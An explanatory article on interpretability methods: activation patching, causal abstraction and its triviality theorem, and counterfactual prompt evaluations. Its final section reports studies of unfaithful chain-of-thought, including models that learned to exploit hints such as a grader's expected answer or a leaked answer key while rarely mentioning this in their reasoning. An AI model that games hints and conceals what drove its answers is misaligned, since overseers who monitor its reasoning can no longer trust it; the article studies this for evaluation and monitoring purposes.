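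The average effect can hide differences between prompts. If patching a head raises the logit difference by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half, the average effect is zero. The average also hid the split between the raters, but here the researcher has already computed the effect for each prompt and only needs to report it.

Some scores discard information even before averaging. Asiaee's recovery score sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. A patch that makes performance worse therefore gets the same score as one that does nothing.

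Researchers can also use patching results to predict how a model will respond to other kinds of prompt, then test those predictions. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a circuit which detects the repeated name should make more errors if both names are repeated. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%. This is good evidence that the circuit captures something real about the model, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people could have found these examples without it.

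### Sufficient but not necessary

Denoising copies a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the component is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can give opposite impressions. In their example, components A and B feed into C, which produces the output.

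| How C combines A and B | Restore A or B alone in a corrupted run | Corrupt A or B alone in a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both (AND) | No effect | Behaviour breaks |
| C needs either one (OR) | Behaviour returns | No effect |

A researcher who used only denoising would miss A and B in the AND circuit, and one who used only noising would miss them in the OR circuit. Each result would be correct. In the OR circuit, for example, the output would have been the same if only A or only B had been missing. But the researcher would be wrong to conclude that the network uses neither.

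Denoising can also make one component look like the whole mechanism. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words to produce "Prize". Restoring the neuron's clean output is enough to restore the answer, because that output already reflects the information the head copied. Noising the head would show that it is also essential to the circuit.

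A component that passes both tests may not be the only mechanism for the behaviour. Showing that it is would require ruling out all the alternatives, and the number of combinations to test doubles with every added component.

### Backup components

OR circuits occur in practice. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over their function. They named the eight most influential of these heads "backup name movers". They suggest, but did not test, that the model developed backups because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network.

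According to Heimersheim and Nanda, research on a similar behaviour, known as the Hydra effect, found that backup components replaced about 70% of the lost contribution. Ablating a component would then show only about 30% of what it normally contributes. This matters for safety if developers are looking for the parts of a model that produce a harmful behaviour, because a small effect from removing one part could mean either that the part is unimportant or that another part would replace it.

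Backups also make it hard to tell when a circuit is complete. When Wang and colleagues disabled every head outside their 26-head circuit, the circuit achieved 87% of the full model's logit difference. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that push towards the wrong name, came even closer to the full model. To test completeness, they removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compared the results. Random removals suggested that the 26-head circuit was nearly complete. But when they searched for the removals that produced the largest gap, they found sets of heads that left the two logit differences as much as 3.09 apart, almost as large as the full model's original logit difference.

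### A direction the network may not use

Researchers often patch a single direction in a layer's activations instead of a whole component, because a concept may be spread across many neurons. Makelov and colleagues used their three-unit network to show how patching a direction can mislead.

Suppose the input is 1 and we patch from a run with input 5. Before the patch, the hidden units are (1, 0, 1). Patching along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally changes them to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch uses the difference in h₁ between the two runs to switch on h₂, which is always 0 on natural inputs. Although h₁ has no connection to the output, and h₃, which normally carries the input to the output, keeps its old value, the patch appears to have found where the network stores its input.

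They then looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching it has the desired effect, to search for a direction that encodes which name comes first. They tried this in the eighth layer's MLP, a block that processes the information at each word separately, and in the residual stream, the running total of all components' outputs. The patches were meant to make the model output the wrong name. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference. A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

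| What the researchers patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of that direction connected to the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The connected part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the whole MLP activation slightly helped the model, but replacing one direction within it removed almost half the logit difference. Leaving out the part of that direction that has no connection to the output eliminated most of this effect. The researchers call this an "interpretability illusion" because the patch seems to have created a pathway instead of finding one. The direction in the residual stream passed the same test.

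Wu, Geiger and colleagues reject this label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They apply the test to h₃, the unit in the three-unit network whose direction Makelov and colleagues consider correct. That direction also has a disconnected part, because an opposite change in h₂ can cancel a change in h₃. Without that part, patching from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore classify the direction of h₃ as an illusion.

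Wu and colleagues also object to using the logit difference as the measure, because a patch can halve it without changing the answer, for example by lowering the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%. Patching in the MLP changed 4% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything, especially as their own search in the residual stream reached 70%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift still matters, because several components often contribute to one answer and three shifts of this size would change it.

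Wu and colleagues show that the test for a disconnected part is not reliable by itself. The comparison with the whole MLP does not depend on that test, and it is still good evidence that this MLP contributes little to the task in normal runs. The two groups agree about what each patch does to the output but disagree about what can be inferred from the patches about the unpatched network, and an exact counterfactual does not resolve that disagreement.

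### Activations that never occur naturally

Patching can produce combinations of activations that no ordinary input would. Suppose the natural values of two activations fill a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the top point gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that this can happen with any shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also tested three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping directions found by a version of DAS. In all three, the altered activations differed from natural ones by more than natural samples differed from each other.

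This doesn't undermine most claims if the later layers cancel the unnatural part. Grant and colleagues construct a case where it matters. A small network assigns an input to class A if any of three units is active. Natural A inputs activate unit 1 or unit 2, and natural B inputs activate none of the three. Adding the average difference between the classes to a B input changes the answer to A, as a researcher would hope. But for one of the two kinds of B input, it does so only by activating unit 3, which no natural input activates.

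In an extended version of the network, the same patch gives the expected answer in some contexts and an unrelated class C in others. Testing the patch only in the first set of contexts would not reveal the problem.

Grant and colleagues reduced the divergence by adding a penalty to DAS that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations that should represent the same values. In a test with artificial data, the measured divergence was 0.032 with ordinary DAS training and 0.007 with a penalty of this kind alone, and accuracy stayed above 99%. A small penalty also reduced divergence in a language model with 7 billion parameters without lowering accuracy. When they trained on some classes of artificial data and tested on others, differences in divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. The penalty makes hidden pathways less likely but does not rule them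 out.

### Finding a fact and editing it

If patching shows where a model stores a fact, editing the model there should be the best way to change that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. For each fact, they added noise to the subject of the prompt, then restored activations in different layers to their values from a run without noise. In one example, noise reduced the probability the model assigned to Seattle as the Space Needle's location from 92.3% to 0.1%, and patching showed which layers could restore the answer.

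The researchers also used ROME, a method that edits the weights of one layer, to replace each fact with a false one. At layer 6, the correlation between the patching effect and the edit's success was −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the patching results raised this to only 94.8%.

ROME's average score at layer 6 was 99%, so patching had little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues found similar results with other editing methods and measures of success. They did find a relationship when they redesigned the editing task to resemble the patching experiment, with the same noise and target answer. Even then, the choice of layer predicted success much better than the patching results did.

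An edit and a patch are different interventions, because a patch replaces activations during one run and an edit changes weights that affect every later run. Makelov and colleagues suggest a more specific explanation, that an edit can create a new pathway in a layer that never stored the fact.

### Newer models and reward models

*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) reports patching experiments on models from the Qwen, Phi, Llama and OLMo families. Each experiment compared two runs that had diverged, copied part of the residual stream from one into the other, and measured how much of the difference in later outputs disappeared. The best patch removed the whole difference in every model. But the study used only eight prompts for each main model and four for each version of OLMo, and it searched all layers for the best result. Patching the residual stream early enough is almost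 the same as changing the input, so removing the whole difference is unsurprising. The result shows that there is a causal path from the patched activations to the later outputs, but not which layers matter most.

*reward-lens* (2026) is a software library that extends patching to reward models. It uses the two responses in a human comparison as the clean and corrupted inputs, so researchers don't have to write their own pairs. But the two responses usually differ in many ways at once, including length, tone and accuracy, so a successful patch may not show which difference the component responds to. Pairs that differ in one feature, like those researchers used to study jargon and flattery, would give clearer results. A patch could then show how a reward model came to score one long response above a short one. This would still be a counterfactual about the reward model, and the rater might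 have chosen the long response for another reason.

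## What does causal abstraction add, and when is it empty?

Activation patching shows how particular activations affect a network's output. Researchers often want to know, more generally, which algorithm the network follows. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model with understandable variables correctly describes a network. To test this, researchers make corresponding interventions on both and check whether the results correspond.

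### Two ways to add three numbers

Suppose a network adds three numbers x, y and z, and we suspect that it adds x and y first. The simple model has one intermediate variable:

S = x + y, output = S + z

The network has two hidden units, and neither of them equals the sum of x and y:

h₁ = 2x + 2y − z, h₂ = 2z − x − y, output = h₁ + h₂

But the two units together determine both the sum and z, because (2h₁ + h₂) / 3 = x + y = S and (h₁ + 2h₂) / 3 = z. These formulas are the alignment map, and its inverse is h₁ = 2S − z and h₂ = 2z − S.

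An interchange intervention takes a variable's value from a run on one input, the source, and puts it into a run on another input, the base. Let the base be (1, 2, 4) and the source (5, 2, 1). In the simple model, S is 7 for the source, so putting it into the base run gives 7 + 4 = 11. In the network, we translate the activations from both runs, replace the base's S with the source's, translate back and compute the output.

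| Run | S | z | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Source | 7 | 1 | 13 | −5 | 8 |
| Base with the source's S | 7 | 4 | 10 | 1 | 11 |

The network also outputs 11. Patching a single unit would not have worked, because copying only h₁ from the source gives 18 and copying only h₂ gives −3.

The general definition has a map τ from states of the network to states of the simple model, and a map ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the simple model. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the requirement that connects them:

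τ(network after intervention i) = simple model after intervention ω(i)

In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the resulting state gives the same result as translating the intervention and applying it to the simple model. This must hold for every intervention that ω covers and for all the simple model's variables, including the intermediate ones.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement of this kind does not by itself show where the network represents each variable. A constructive abstraction therefore also gives each variable of the simple model its own group of network variables, with no overlap between groups. The addition network has no such grouping of its original units, but it has one after the translation into S and z.

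Causal abstraction can distinguish algorithms that always give the same answers. A rival model of the addition network adds y and z first:

T = y + z, output = x + T

Comparing inputs and outputs could not distinguish the two models. But the inputs (1, 2, 4) and (2, 1, 4) produce the same hidden activations, even though T is 6 for the first and 5 for the second. The hidden layer therefore does not contain T, because no function of the hidden units could recover it.

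### Swaps that should matter and swaps that should not

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tested swaps after which the network gives the output that the simple model predicts. In the addition network, it is 100% for S. However, this metric checks only the output. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) note in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* that the intermediate variables may still disagree, so a perfect score does not prove that the simple model is an abstraction of the network.

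Causal scrubbing instead makes swaps that should leave the behaviour unchanged. If the part of the hidden layer that we translate as S depends only on x + y, we can replace its value for (1, 2, 4) with its value for (0, 3, 9), and the output should still be 7, which it is. If that part depended only on x, we could also use its value for (1, 5, 0), which has the same x, without changing the output. But the output changes to 10, so this second hypothesis is wrong.

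A vague hypothesis can pass this test easily. If someone claims only that a component may depend on every detail of the input, the test allows no swaps between different inputs, so nothing can contradict the claim. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues treat scrubbing, patching and several other methods as special cases of one framework.

### How researchers learn an alignment map

In the addition network, we could work out the alignment map from the equations. In a real network, researchers usually have to search for one. Distributed alignment search (DAS) does this by training a rotation of a layer's activations:

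1. Choose a simple model, a layer, and the number of dimensions in that layer that each variable will occupy.
2. Start with an arbitrary rotation.
3. Pick a base and a source, and compute the simple model's output after the swap.
4. Run the network on both inputs, rotate the two sets of activations, copy the variable's dimensions from the source to the base, rotate back, and finish the base run.
5. Adjust the rotation to make the simple model's output more probable.
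6. Repeat for many pairs, then measure the accuracy on new ones.

The network's weights stay fixed throughout. The training loss is

Loss = −Σ log p(simple model's output | base run after the swap)

An early success involved a small network that had to decide whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm first checks each pair for a match and then compares the two results. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, researchers could not map this algorithm onto groups of individual neurons, but a rotation was enough to reveal it.

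Wu and others (2023) then applied the approach to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model. They asked it whether a price fell between two numbers, and found that its activations matched an algorithm with two yes-or-no variables, one for each end of the range. They used a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions each variable needs. This was important evidence at the time that causal abstraction could work on language models, not just toy networks.

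But DAS trains its map to make the swaps succeed. If the map is flexible enough, they might succeed because the map itself has learned the algorithm, even if the network doesn't implement it.

### Why any network can match any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this problem is as bad as it could be if there are no limits on the map. For any network and any algorithm that solves the same task, there is an alignment map under which every interchange intervention gives the result that the algorithm predicts. The theorem has five assumptions:

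- The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an infinite one. This is true of all finite texts.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- From every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a unit of its own, in the right order, with a spare unit in every layer.
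- The network solves the task.

The addition network breaks the second assumption, since it gives (1, 2, 4) and (2, 1, 4) the same hidden activations. That is why we could rule out T. Language models are less forgetful. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer, the usual type of language model, satisfies this assumption with probability 1 when its weights are random, provided that activations are exact real numbers. (Computers round them.)

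The proof builds the map layer by layer. The inputs are countable, so the activation vectors that arise from them, including after swaps, are countable too. Vectors of real numbers are uncountable, so there are always unused ones left. The map can therefore give each vector that occurs in a layer a code in which every coordinate, taken alone, identifies the whole vector. Each of the algorithm's variables gets one coordinate, and we can compute the variable's value from that coordinate because it identifies all the information the layer contains about the input.

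Swapping a coordinate between runs creates a mixed code that normal runs do not produce. The map has to translate this code back into activations, but it can use any activations not already matched to another code. It matches the mixed code to activations that make the network produce the output the algorithm predicts.

Suppose we want to show that a network adds y and z first, when it actually does something else. With the base (1, 2, 4) and the source (5, 2, 1), the rival model takes x from the base and y + z from the source, so it predicts 1 + 3 = 4. The map works like a lookup table, translating the mixed code for this and every other pair into activations that make the network output the predicted answer. The network only has to record its inputs and be able to produce each output, because the map determines which output it gives.

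### Perfect scores for untrained networks

The theorem shows that such maps exist, but not that anyone could learn them from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map on several networks. The simplest used groups of neurons unchanged, the second used linear maps like those in DAS, and the third used reversible neural networks, which can distort the activations in complicated ways without losing information.

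The first task was to compare two pairs. With linear maps, accuracy for the natural algorithm fell sharply in the network's third layer, which suggested that the two intermediate results were mainly in the earlier layers. With reversible networks, accuracy was almost perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the results were. The most flexible maps also scored over 80% on a network with random weights.

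One algorithm, which copied the first object and then computed the answer in a single step, scored about 50% with every kind of map. A reversible network fitted over 99% of the examples when trained on only 1,000, but it could not fit the full training set of 1.28 million. The researchers concluded that the network was too small to learn the complicated map the theorem requires.

The second task was indirect object identification, which researchers had already studied in GPT-2 Small. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB (Mary, John, Mary, John) or ABBA (Mary, John, John, Mary). Sutter and colleagues tested it on models with 31 million to 410 million parameters from Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published versions from throughout training.

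With a reversible network as the map, interchange intervention accuracy was 100% for randomly initialised models of every size. These models had not learned any language, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. The algorithm also aligned with the two smallest models after training, although they never learned the task and their scores were lower than before training.

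The maps needed for a high score became simpler during training. The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. With an eight-layer reversible network as the map, the score was almost 100% at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached 100% only later in training, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. Accuracy with linear maps roughly tracked the model's own performance.

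### Many explanations of one small network

Even without such flexible maps, several incompatible explanations may fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute xor. The network was small enough for them to search through the possible explanations.

They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute xor correctly when everything else is removed. They found 85, and on average they could interpret each in about 536 ways as a combination of logic gates. They then tried causal abstraction, starting with an algorithm and looking for places where the network might implement it. They tested only two algorithms, using maps from groups of neurons, and found 159 different maps with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

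Larger networks had more explanations, with the median number of perfect maps rising from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers widened from two units to five. Fewer than 2% of all the networks had exactly one. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because it left less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off after four functions.

Méloux and colleagues ask whether it matters that a network can have several explanations. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network might likewise accept several explanations of it. But explanations that agree on all the tested inputs may disagree on others, so a developer who relies on one to predict a model's behavior in a new situation needs a reason to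 prefer it.

### Allowing only linear maps

The most common response to the triviality theorem is to allow only linear maps, as DAS already does. This rules out the lookup tables in the proof, and Sutter and colleagues have evidence that it helps. They trained networks on a logic task that two algorithms can solve, because

(A and B) or (B and C) = B and (A or C)

The first algorithm computes the two "and"s and combines them, while the second computes "A or C" and combines the result with B. The researchers trained one network to follow each algorithm, so they knew which algorithm was correct for each network. With linear maps, the correct algorithm scored almost 100% in the second layer of each network, while the incorrect one scored about 75% there in the first network and 65% in the second. With reversible networks as maps, both algorithms scored almost 100% in both networks.

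However, this test favours linear maps because the training procedure forced each network to store the variables in particular neurons. It does not show that linear maps would find an algorithm whose variables a network encoded in some other way.

Geiger, Harding and Icard list studies that found networks encoding variables linearly for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and much else, but they note that these studies assumed linearity when they searched. They knew of no non-linearly encoded variable that played a causal role in a pretrained large language model. Non-linear encodings do occur in small recurrent networks. When Csordás and others (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols, some stored a symbol in the direction of a vector and the symbol's position in the vector's length.

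Sutter and colleagues see more evidence against linearity, including research that found the days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers in a helix. The disagreement is partly about definitions. A circle lies in a two-dimensional plane, so a linear map can isolate the plane even though no single direction represents the day. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) says that concepts often behave like approximately linear directions, but finds that they seldom match the ideal pattern perfectly in real networks.

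Linear maps do not guarantee a unique explanation either. A network could copy x, y and z into three hidden units and then add all three in one step. We can rotate the first two units so that one new dimension is proportional to x + y. Swapping that dimension between runs changes the output exactly as the model with S predicts. If we instead rotate the last two units to get a dimension proportional to y + z, swapping it matches the model with T equally well. Both models score 100%, although the network adds neither pair first.

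*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) restricts the maps further by limiting how much they can stretch activations, but notes that the map between a network and a simple model is not unique. Restricting the maps to linear ones therefore makes a match harder to obtain by accident, but a match still does not show that the network takes the steps in the simple model.

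### Penalising complicated maps

Another option is to allow non-linear maps but prefer simple ones. Researchers faced the same problem with probes, since a powerful probe may learn to compute a property that the network doesn't compute. They tried measuring how much a probe could memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and counting the bits needed to describe it. Sutter and colleagues say this debate never produced an agreed answer, and they know of no principled way to balance accuracy against complexity for alignment maps.

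The Pythia results suggest that it is useful to compare trained and untrained networks. An eight-layer map scores about the same on the model before and after training, so its success is almost no evidence about what the model learned. A linear map scores much better after training, which shows that training made the variable easier to extract. This comparison does not require a fixed limit on the map's complexity, but it cannot show that the model uses the variable, for the same reason that a successful probe cannot.

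Preferring simple algorithms is easier to justify if networks tend to learn simple solutions. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite evidence that networks do, and that the ability to generalise sometimes appears together with algorithmic structure in the hidden layers. In the xor networks, though, simplicity did not single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

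### Testing the map on new cases

A lookup table fails on cases it doesn't contain. Sutter and colleagues checked for this by training the map on sentences with one set of names and testing it on sentences with entirely different names. Even a complex map then failed on the randomly initialised model. On the trained model, the reversible network still scored 100%, and linear maps did fairly well. The earlier perfect scores for untrained models had depended on using the same names in training and testing.

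Geiger, Harding and Icard centre their reply on prediction. They accept the theorem, and are even willing to say that a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, but they deny that every such match is a good explanation. They illustrate the difference with a circuit for the comparison task that has two intermediate variables. One records whether the first pair matches, and nothing else in the circuit uses it. The other is already the final answer, which the circuit computes from all four objects in one step.

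Under a suitable map, this circuit still counts as implementing the natural algorithm, which checks each pair and compares the results. But to set "the first pair matches" to false, the experimenter has to replace the rule that computes the final answer, so most of the algorithm is in the intervention. We would have no reason to expect a child who solved the task this way to succeed with new kinds of object, whereas a child who checked each pair would only need to learn how to tell the new objects apart.

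Some evidence suggests that good alignments predict behaviour. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Huang and others (2025), who used linear maps to predict how well models would do on variants of familiar tasks. For example, a question about whether a price lies in a range might give the price in Turkish lira. The models tended to answer correctly when their activations showed that they had fitted the new input into the existing algorithm.

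The reply is too optimistic in describing the maps in Sutter and colleagues' experiments as very hard to find. That was true only for the algorithm that copied the first object. The researchers learned most of the other maps with ordinary training.

So far, tests on new cases have distinguished networks that can do a task from networks that cannot. It is less clear whether they can show which of two algorithms a capable network uses. In the logic task, the wrong algorithm scored almost 100% on examples held out from the map's training, but those examples came from the same distribution as the training examples. A stronger test would compare rival algorithms on a new kind of input. The test with new names used such inputs, but only for a single algorithm.

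*Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) tries to build this requirement into the learning process. The environment in which researchers learn an abstraction affects how well it generalises, so the paper aims for a map that works across a range of environments. The range still has to include the kind of change that matters, because a map that works for all names may fail for a different sentence structure.

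### Testing what the explanation leaves out

Most explanations of a network cover only a small part of it, on the assumption that the rest doesn't matter. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues tested how much difference checking this assumption makes. They built a benchmark of ten systems whose correct explanations are uncontroversial, then altered the systems or the explanations to make the explanations wrong. They compared over thirty measures of how well an explanation fits, including predictive accuracy, probing and several measures based on interventions.

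Only the measures based on interventions reliably distinguished correct explanations from incorrect ones, and only when they also intervened on the parts of the system that the explanation left out. The researchers propose one such measure, the causal abstraction error. It compares the simple model's variables with the translated state of the real system under each sampled intervention, then combines the differences. It passed every test in the benchmark, sometimes with only 30 sampled interventions.

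A check like this might expose the maps in the triviality proof. There, the spare coordinate in each layer carries the information that the lookup table needs, so changing that coordinate should disrupt the output. But a legitimate explanation can also fail the check. If we had mapped only S to the hidden layer of the addition network, the leftover part would have contained z, and changing it would have changed the output. The explanation would have passed only after we added z to it.

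Méloux and colleagues built all the alignment maps in the benchmark by hand. They have shown that their measure detects a wrong explanation when the map is sensible, but they have not shown that it detects a flexible map trained to make a wrong explanation fit.

### Which level, and which assumption?

Strict causal abstraction is a level 3 relation. The simple model and the network must match for each setting of the background factors, not just on average, which Méloux and colleagues call pointwise counterfactual consistency. For random systems, some researchers use a weaker, level 2 form that compares only the distribution of outcomes under each intervention. By that standard, the model with indifferent raters would be a perfect abstraction of the model with divided raters, even though the two differ on what any given rater would have done.

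Interchange intervention accuracy, like an average patching score, is level 2 evidence. Researchers use it to support the level 3 claim that the network computes its answers the same way the simple model does.

Testing more swaps would improve the estimate of the average, but it would not solve the problem that Sutter and colleagues found. Their theorem provides a map for which every permitted swap succeeds, and the match is still uninformative. A match is informative only under an assumption about how networks encode information, usually that each variable occupies its own linear part of a layer. The swaps cannot test this assumption independently, because every swap uses the map to decide which activations to change.

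Suppose a developer finds a linear map under which a chatbot first decides whether a request is harmful and then whether to refuse. Swapping the first decision between prompts changes the refusals as predicted. To conclude that the chatbot makes its decisions in this order, the developer also needs evidence that its later layers normally read harmfulness from the same part of the activations. Correct predictions about unfamiliar kinds of request would be some evidence of that, but a higher score on the original prompts would not.

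## Are counterfactual evaluations really counterfactual?

Developers also test models without looking inside them, by changing something in a prompt, running the model again and comparing the answers. Many researchers call the edited prompt a "counterfactual". *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) explains the idea with a well-known hiring study in which faculty members assessed applications for a laboratory manager job. The applications were identical except for the applicant's name, which was either John or Jennifer, and the faculty members tended to favour John.

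Each professor saw only one application. The study therefore measured the average effect of the name, which is a level 2 quantity, and could not show whether a professor who turned Jennifer down would have hired John. Most prompt edits provide the same kind of evidence. A language model usually picks each word at random, using probabilities it computes from the text so far. Running it on an edited prompt produces a fresh draw from new probabilities, which may differ from the answer it would have given if the prompt had been edited the first time.

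### What an edited prompt measures

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man and candidate B a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, the model chose B 74% of the time. With the genders swapped and everything else the same, it chose B only 30% of the time. Its explanations often mentioned age and skills but never gender.

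The fall from 74% to 30% is the effect of an intervention on the prompt. The counterfactual question is whether the model, in a particular run where it chose B, would have chosen A if the genders had been swapped. If we treat the percentages as exact, the model chose B in 74 of every 100 runs and would choose B in 30 after the swap. At most 26 of those 30 could be runs where it originally chose A, so the model would still have chosen B in between 4 and 30 of the original 74. The answer is therefore yes for between about 60% and 95% of the runs in which it chose B. The exact share depends on how the model samples its words.

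Some evaluations avoid this problem by setting the model's temperature to 0, so that it always chooses the most probable word. If the same prompt then always produces the same answer, comparing two runs gives an exact counterfactual about the model. The percentage of questions on which the answer changes is still an average, like a patching score.

### Does stated reasoning reveal the causes of an answer?

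Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers would like to monitor this text for signs of trouble, but that works only if the text is faithful, meaning it reflects what led to the answer. In 2023, Turpin and others showed that it often isn't. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but their reasoning didn't mention it.

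Chen and others (2025) tested newer models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. They added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did in 39%. In another experiment, models learned to exploit hints through reinforcement learning, but mentioned doing so in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

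Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied the design to 12 models with publicly available weights and 498 questions:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Add a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, and ask again.
3. Count the hint as influential if the model switches to that wrong answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The models acknowledged 69.7% of the 10,276 influential hints. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied with the kind of hint.

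| Hint | Share acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags in the prompt appear to contain the answer key | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% |

Young set the temperature to 0, so if the companies hosting the models returned the same answer every time, step 3 found exact counterfactuals. With random sampling, some of the switches would have happened by chance. Suppose a model picks a certain wrong answer 10% of the time, whether or not there is a hint. It would appear to switch to that answer in 9% of comparisons, and the evaluation would count its reasoning as unfaithful for leaving out a hint that had no effect.

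Step 4 is a separate problem because someone has to decide what counts as acknowledging a hint. The figures above come from a single language model used as a judge. A second procedure, using keywords and a panel of three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6% for the same cases. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two rates were 68% and 99%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% with the first judge, almost twice its score in Chen and others' study. Young suggests that this may be because the new hints were more explicit, the model had changed, or the judge was more lenient.

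It also matters which text the monitor reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) checks a model's reasoning and final answer separately for keywords about the hint. Of 10,506 influenced cases, 55.4% contained these keywords in the reasoning but not in the answer, and 11.8% contained them in neither. An answer may omit the hint only because it is short, but a user who sees only the answer would still not learn about the hint.

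### Beyond planted hints

Hints test only the influences that researchers thought of planting. Matton and colleagues instead had a language model list the concepts in each question, such as the candidates' ages and genders, and write versions of the question with one concept changed or removed. They sampled 50 responses to each version. The effect of a concept is the average of

D_KL(P(answer | edited question) ‖ P(answer | original question))

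over the edits. D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The researchers then measured how often the explanations implied that each concept had mattered. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two measures, so it is high if the explanations cite the concepts with large effects.

On 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, faithfulness was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical questions, it was 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, respectively. The uncertainty was large, with a 90% interval of 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o on the social bias questions.

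The individual cases are more informative than the scores. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asked who was incompetent. The models almost always said this couldn't be determined, and the two GPT models explained that the question was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, both GPT models frequently chose the man who had asked for help. The question was no less ambiguous without that information, so ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training makes these models avoid choosing when a question mentions social identity.

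They call their effects "individual" because each one belongs to a single question. But each effect is still an average over answers to that question. As with the raters who were divided about length, the average can be zero even if the edit would have reversed every answer.

Another group of tests edits the reasoning instead of the question. *RFEval* (2026) inserts flawed reasoning and examines how the model continues. A correction counts as faithful only if the model states it openly. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts one step and deletes the steps that follow. Both papers call these edits counterfactual, but they are interventions on the written reasoning, and they test something different from the hint tests. Suppose a hint leads a model to write a slanted argument for the suggested answer without mentioning the hint, and corrupting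 that argument would change the answer. The reasoning then affects the answer, but it would still fail a hint test because it doesn't disclose that the argument came from the hint.

### Training models to report influences

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) uses prompt edits to make reasoning more faithful. A model answers a question that contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion. A second model, the monitor, reads the reasoning and predicts what the first model would answer without the cue. Training rewards reasoning that makes this prediction correct. The first model may still defer to professors, as long as its reasoning reveals that it does.

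The monitor's score is

√(share of real influences detected × (1 − share of false alarms))

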